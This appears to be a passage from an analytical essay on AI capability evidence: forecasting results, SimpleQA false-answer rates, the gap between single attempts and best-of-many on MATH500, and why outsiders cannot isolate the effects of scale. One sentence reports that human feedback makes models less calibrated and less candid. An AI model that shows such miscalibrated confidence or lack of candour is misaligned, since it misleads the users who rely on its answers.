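Tools and long reasoning contributed to these results. The forecasting systems search the news, and some of the best combine models from several companies or use data behind paywalls. Metaculus entered eight models in two versions each, with the same prompt but different amounts of reasoning. The version with more reasoning scored higher every time, which would happen by chance once in 256 trials. The evidence that search helped is weaker. With the model DeepSeek-R1, the difference in score between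 using Metaculus's usual news search and doing no research was too small to be conclusive.

Parity on ordinary forecasts doesn't extend to every kind of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Someone choosing between two policies needs answers to such questions, and experts consulted for the article thought the systems were still behind the best people at answering them.

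The published error rates on plain facts are older and much worse. GPT-4.5 gave false answers to 37.1% of the SimpleQA questions, which are deliberately difficult. Its correct and false answers add up to 99.6%, so it almost never declined to answer. For o1 the sum was 91%, which suggests it declined about 9% of the questions. These scores are from February 2025, so newer models may do better.

A model's single answers also remain less reliable than the best of many attempts. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B could solve 95% of the MATH500 problems at least once in 256 attempts, but a given attempt was right only 76% of the time. Larger models have smaller gaps on such easy problems, but a user would still have to know which questions the model answers inconsistently. Human feedback also causes problems with models' confidence, which make them less calibrated and less candid. These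 models also do more than answer questions. OpenAI promoted even GPT-4.5 for automating tasks with many steps.

### What outsiders cannot separate

The leading laboratories do not publish their models' architectures, so estimates of how much scale contributed depend on guesses about size and compute. Even comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 does not isolate the effect of scale, because GPT-4.5 combined a larger training run with changes that OpenAI has not described. OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty by publishing GPT-4.5's scores from before post-training, as it did for GPT-4.

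No lab has reported training an otherwise unchanged GPT-3 with at least a thousand times the compute. A fair test would keep the 2020 design and training objective, supply enough text, and give the finished model the best prompts and many attempts. It would show what scale can do without later methods, but a lab has little reason to pay for a model it expects to be worse than its others.

Even that experiment would be difficult to run cleanly now. The web contains a lot of chatbot text, including worked solutions from models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. A new base model trained on the web would learn from those solutions even if it were trained only to predict the next token. Epoch AI raises a similar problem about compute: if a large model writes training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's training should count towards the small one's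 total. A laboratory could avoid much of this by using only text from before 2020, but it would have far less text than a model of that size needs.
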